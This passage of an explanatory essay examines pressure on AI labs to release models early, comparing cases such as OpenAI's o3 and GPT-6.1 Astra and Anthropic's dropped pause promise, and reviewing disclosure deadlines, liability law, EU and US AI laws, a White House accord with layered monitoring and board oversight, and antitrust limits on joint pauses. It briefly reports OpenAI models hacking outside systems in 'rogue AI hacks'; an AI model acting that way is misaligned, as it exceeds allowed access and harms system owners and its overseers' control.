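The cases differ in how much caution would have cost the company, who could have stopped the launch and how much outsiders could check.

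| Case | What the company did | Cost of being careful | Who could stop it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 tests, 2025 | Gave some testers only days | A delay of weeks or months | OpenAI's leaders | Very little before launch |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Launched despite testers' unease, then withdrew it | A short delay to a routine update | OpenAI's leaders | The fault, once the update was public |
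| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Removed it | A pause of unknown length | Anthropic's leaders | The old and new wording |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Limited it to selected organizations | Lost sales to everyone else | Anthropic's leaders | Selected organizations could try the model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Canceled the release | About a month or two without a new model | OpenAI's leaders | The decision, but not the detailed results |

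The cost of keeping a promise partly explains whether companies kept it. Anthropic dropped the promise that could have cost it the most, since a pause might have lasted for years while rivals carried on. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra and restricting Mythos Preview were expensive, but neither company had to stop competing. The GPT-4o update is an exception, because OpenAI launched it even though waiting would have cost little.

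In that case the kind of evidence probably mattered more. The testers of GPT-4o had only an impression, which conflicted with the numbers, while the testers of GPT-6.1 Astra could show that it did worse than its predecessor on two measures. A clear test result seems easier to act on, which is a reason to develop tests for a fault before it appears in a product.

In every case, the company's own leaders made the final decision about release. They also knew the most about the financial cost of delay, so the people judging the safety evidence were the same people under pressure to launch. OpenAI's leaders canceled a release in 2026, but nobody outside the company could have forced them to.

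Outsiders could compare two versions of a company's framework and see that a clause had been removed, but they couldn't see how many hours testers had spent with a model or what a failed test had found. A company that quietly did less testing would therefore attract less criticism than one that openly changed its policy. Anthropic changed its policy openly in February 2026, whereas the shorter tests of o3 became public only because people talked to a newspaper.

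Both companies now say that voluntary promises are not enough. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants governments and outside auditors to enforce the frameworks. In December 2026, OpenAI said that its pause had hurt its competitive position and proposed rules that would apply to every leading developer. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before its models passed certain limits. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be and what a developer would have to do to pass.

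## Can customers, outside researchers and laws make companies test first?

Customers, researchers and governments can discourage companies from shipping early, but most of what they do takes effect after release. Companies patch a flaw faster when researchers publish it, but it is much less clear that they test more before launch. European law comes closer to requiring tests before launch, but its main security rules for ordinary software do not apply until December 2027. American AI laws mostly require companies to publish their plans and results. Rivals could remove launch pressure directly by agreeing to wait for each other, but antitrust law may forbid such an agreement.

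Customers have the simplest method, which is to refuse to buy. This worked for the businesses that bought Netscape's servers and for those that followed Gartner's advice about Microsoft's web server. A large buyer can also ask for test results or run its own trial before paying. A household can do neither, and it has no payment to withhold if the product is free.

### Disclosure deadlines

A researcher who finds a security flaw usually tells the company privately, so that it can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. But if nobody else knows about the flaw, the company has little reason to hurry. Since 2000 the CERT Coordination Center has therefore published flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It makes exceptions, for instance when attackers are already using the flaw or when the fix requires a change to a common technical standard.

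Project Zero, a team of security researchers that Google set up in 2014, gives companies 90 days to patch a flaw before it publishes the details. If the company patches the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the patch. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the company gets seven days instead of 90.

Disclosure deadlines can hurt users when a company narrowly misses one. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The decision looked worse because Google competed with Microsoft, but the deadlines would put little pressure on companies if Project Zero extended them whenever one asked.

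Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang measured how publicly disclosing a software flaw affects how quickly it is patched in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT and the website SecurityFocus. Once a flaw was public, a company that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so on any given day. If a secret flaw had a 1% chance of being patched each day, multiplying that chance by two and a half would raise the chance of a patch within 30 days from 26% to 53%.

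Companies were slower to patch flaws that CERT had not published, so who publishes a flaw seems to matter. Open-source developers patched faster than makers of closed software. The researchers could not choose at random which flaws became public, and some of the published ones may have attracted more attention for other reasons. Still, the effect is large and is consistent with companies disliking customers knowing about an unpatched flaw.

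Laws seem to speed up patches too. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that vendors reacted faster under legislative pressure. Vendors also patched flaws that could expose or alter data sooner than flaws that could only make a system unavailable. Laws on personal data may be part of the reason, since they punish leaks more than outages.

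A disclosure deadline affects testing before launch only if it makes bugs more expensive. In the earlier example, a firm with a rival tested for three weeks because each bug left at launch cost it $20,000. Suppose meeting the deadline adds $10,000 to the cost of each bug that outsiders find. If they find every bug, the firm now tests for six weeks. If they find only one in ten, the average cost per bug rises by $1,000 and the firm still tests for three weeks.

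For most of the last 25 years, outsiders probably found too few flaws for patching deadlines to change launch dates much. AI models may be changing this because they find vulnerabilities cheaply. But companies that have learned to patch quickly because of these deadlines may feel safer shipping early, as in *Sell First, Fix Later*.

### Why software licenses left losses with users

If a faulty toaster burns down a kitchen, the owner can usually sue the manufacturer. Software companies have mostly avoided such claims through their licenses, which typically offer the program "as is" and limit any compensation to the price the customer paid. Software failures also often cause only financial loss, and American courts tend to reject negligence claims for financial loss alone. After an attack, the company can blame the criminal or the customer who did not install the patch.

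A license can limit what a software company owes for a bug it knew about, as a case from Washington State shows. In 1993 the construction firm M.A. Mortenson prepared a bid with a program from Timberline Software, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the state's supreme court held that the license limited Mortenson's claim to what it had paid for the software.

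The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, changes this for consumers. It treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries must make it national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The company cannot exclude this liability in a license.

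Two of the rules could affect testing directly. Under the first, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A tester's warning that the company ignored could therefore be used as evidence against it. Under the second, the company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defense might work for a new kind of failure, but not for one that a routine test would have revealed.

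But people can claim under the directive only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Businesses cannot claim, and nobody can claim for purely financial loss, so most of the damage from Code Red and Nimda would not be covered. Claims about AI search assistants would be harder to decide because the directive does not treat information as a product. If a diver followed dangerous advice from a chatbot like Bard, a court would have to decide whether the defect was in the software or only in the information.

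Partial liability could still lengthen testing. If users in the worked example recovered a fifth of their losses on average, the firm with a rival would test for five weeks. It would test for three weeks if it paid only for patches and 11 if it paid for all the harm. No one yet knows how much real users will recover, because the first products covered by the new rules have not gone on sale.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

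The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, requires software and connected devices to meet security standards before they go on sale. From 11 December 2027, a company may not sell a product with a known vulnerability that attackers could exploit. It must also assess the product's risks, test its security regularly and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Authorities will be able to order products off the market and fine companies up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

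In the invented photo-sharing company, the product manager shipped the app despite the tester's warning about private albums. The new law's ban on known vulnerabilities would have changed that decision by making it illegal. A manager could still try to avoid the ban by giving testers no time to find anything, although the duties to assess risks and test are meant to prevent this.

Most companies will check their own products. Makers of browsers and operating systems may do so only if they follow recognized European standards. Otherwise, an outside body has to assess the product. The law also lets companies release unfinished versions for a limited time if they label them clearly and offer them only for testing. That rule is sensible for real betas, but a company in a hurry may be tempted to use the label more loosely. The law mostly leaves out services used through a website, so it will do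 little about AI search assistants.

One part of the law already applies. Since 11 September 2026, companies have had to alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Like a disclosure deadline, this rule applies after a product is released.

### What AI laws require before release

The EU's AI Act directly requires testing. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them by standardized methods, try to make them misbehave, document the results and reduce serious risks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break them. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and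 have it restricted or withdrawn.

But a company does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, and the Act sets no minimum number of testing hours. A company could therefore comply by running a fairly shallow test, at least until the AI Office objected.

California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish certain information about each new model before or at its release. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's attorney general enforces it. These developers are now legally required to keep safety promises that used to be voluntary, but they still choose what to promise.

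*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, defends this approach. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad, but waiting may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose evidence that the government can check. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.) AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

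The legislature weakened the law before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. They also required developers to send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally, instead of publishing those assessments. According to Steptoe, another law firm, earlier proposals included outside audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems, but the final law has neither.

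SB 53's narrower scope soon mattered, because the law did not cover the OpenAI hack of that summer, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Pho also reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake. California has since adopted more laws, which set standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

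New York's RAISE Act is similar. Its text, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, requires a transparency report before or at the release of each new model. Large developers must review their frameworks every year and, if they materially change one, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Act would therefore have allowed Anthropic to remove its promise to pause, provided that it published its reasons.

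Both states had considered a stronger rule. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the final version of the RAISE Act does not include it.

As of early December 2026, New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as both the date it takes effect and the deadline for developers to register. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives maximum penalties of $1 million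 for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A similar law in Illinois also takes effect in 2027.

### The White House commitments of 2026

The US government has relied on voluntary agreements. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks AI companies to let the government examine advanced models for a month before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is longer than some testers had with OpenAI's o3. But the government had not published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders had trouble judging what it did with the time. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a September letter from a group of AI policy advocates, asked Trump to release it.

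On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
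3. An independent outside auditor checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

On paper, this is a better arrangement than most companies in this history had, because people outside the product team can take a problem to the board. The fourth layer matters most. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If so, OpenAI's staff had noticed the danger, and the company needed somebody with the power to act on it.

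However, the accord includes no penalties and does not explicitly give the auditor or the board committee the power to stop a release. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

| Rule | Required before or at release | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
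| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluations, attack tests and risk reduction | The company; the AI Office can investigate | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; loss of the EU market | In force |
| California SB 53 | A published framework and a report on the model | The company; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | A published framework and a report on the model | The company; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
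| Executive order of June 2026 | A month of government access, if the company agrees | The federal government | None | In effect, voluntary |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and an outside audit | Internal team, auditor and board committee | None | In effect, voluntary |

The state fines are too small to outweigh much launch pressure. A company just large enough for the New York law to apply takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue. The EU's 3% fine equals about 11 days' revenue. A company that expected to lose weeks of sales to a rival might accept that fine too, but it could hardly accept losing access to the European market.

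The state laws may work better through embarrassment than through fines. It would now be illegal in California to delay a safety report as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a company can still publish its report on launch day, when it is too late for outsiders to argue for postponing the launch.

### Could rivals agree to wait?

If two rivals both wait, neither loses customers to the other. In the worked example, an agreement to wait would cut the cost of a week's delay back to about $100,000, and the firm would again test for seven weeks instead of three.

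Each company would gain by breaking the agreement and launching in the third week, so each has to be able to check on the other. Companies can easily see a launch, but by then the agreement has already been broken. The White House Accord avoids this problem because it does not limit speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because without a limit each lab still gains as much from going faster. The accord's audits could reduce the danger in other ways, for instance by leading labs to work harder on safety.

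US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to hold back new products limits what customers can buy, so it looks much like the agreements the law is meant to prevent. Safety is not a reliable defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding by its members and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, and said that was a question for Congress.

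Agreements between companies to delay a product for safety deserve suspicion, because companies can also agree to delay an expensive safety feature to save money. In 1969 the US government accused the major carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers settled the case without admitting to this.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action can discourage AI companies from cooperating even where cooperation would be legal. The forms of cooperation Felstead lists include testing each other's models, sharing accident reports, pooling computing power for safety research and pausing development if a model passes a danger threshold. These probably carry very different legal risks, because a joint pause withholds new products from customers and testing a rival's model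 does not. OpenAI and Anthropic openly tested each other's models in 2025.

The fear of a lawsuit turned out to be realistic. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work could go ahead without one. The subscribers will have to show an agreement, because competitors can legally reach the same opinion separately. But even a weak case can lead company lawyers to advise against meeting with competitors.

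Eleven days later, leaders of all four companies, along with those of Meta and Nvidia, promised in the White House Accord to meet regularly and set safety standards. The president's support does not exempt the companies from antitrust law, and private customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

The US Chamber of Commerce questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to publish guidance. Guidance seems the better option for joint testing, because an exemption broad enough to be useful might also cover agreements that only protect profits. Regulators could instead explain that companies may share test methods and accident reports but not launch dates or prices. Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024. Felstead also suggests legislation modeled on existing laws for joint research and information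 sharing.

Guidance from regulators would probably not be enough to protect companies that agree to delay launches together, because regulators can promise not to sue but cannot stop customers from suing. A law that set the same testing requirement for everyone would avoid this problem, since companies that obey it are not making an agreement with each other. Felstead cites Article 55 of the EU AI Act as a rule that improves safety practices in a coordinated way.

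### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Testing rules that apply to every company may be easiest for the largest ones to follow. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, are eroding their commercial advantage. A costly testing requirement might remove some of those competitors. If an outside audit cost a hypothetical $2 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of its revenue on it, while a company with $10 million would spend 20%.

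This is a good reason to look closely at who drafts the rules, but it is a weak objection to the current state laws. New York's requirements start at $500 million in revenue, and California also reserves its main duties for large developers, so start-ups avoid most of the cost. The objection is stronger against a joint pause, which would protect the leading companies from each other and perhaps from newcomers.

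Exempting small companies also has a drawback, because they too can release dangerous models. In its findings in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature accepts that smaller developers' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more laws. A small company with one product and little money may also feel more launch pressure than a large one, and have fewer people to test the product.
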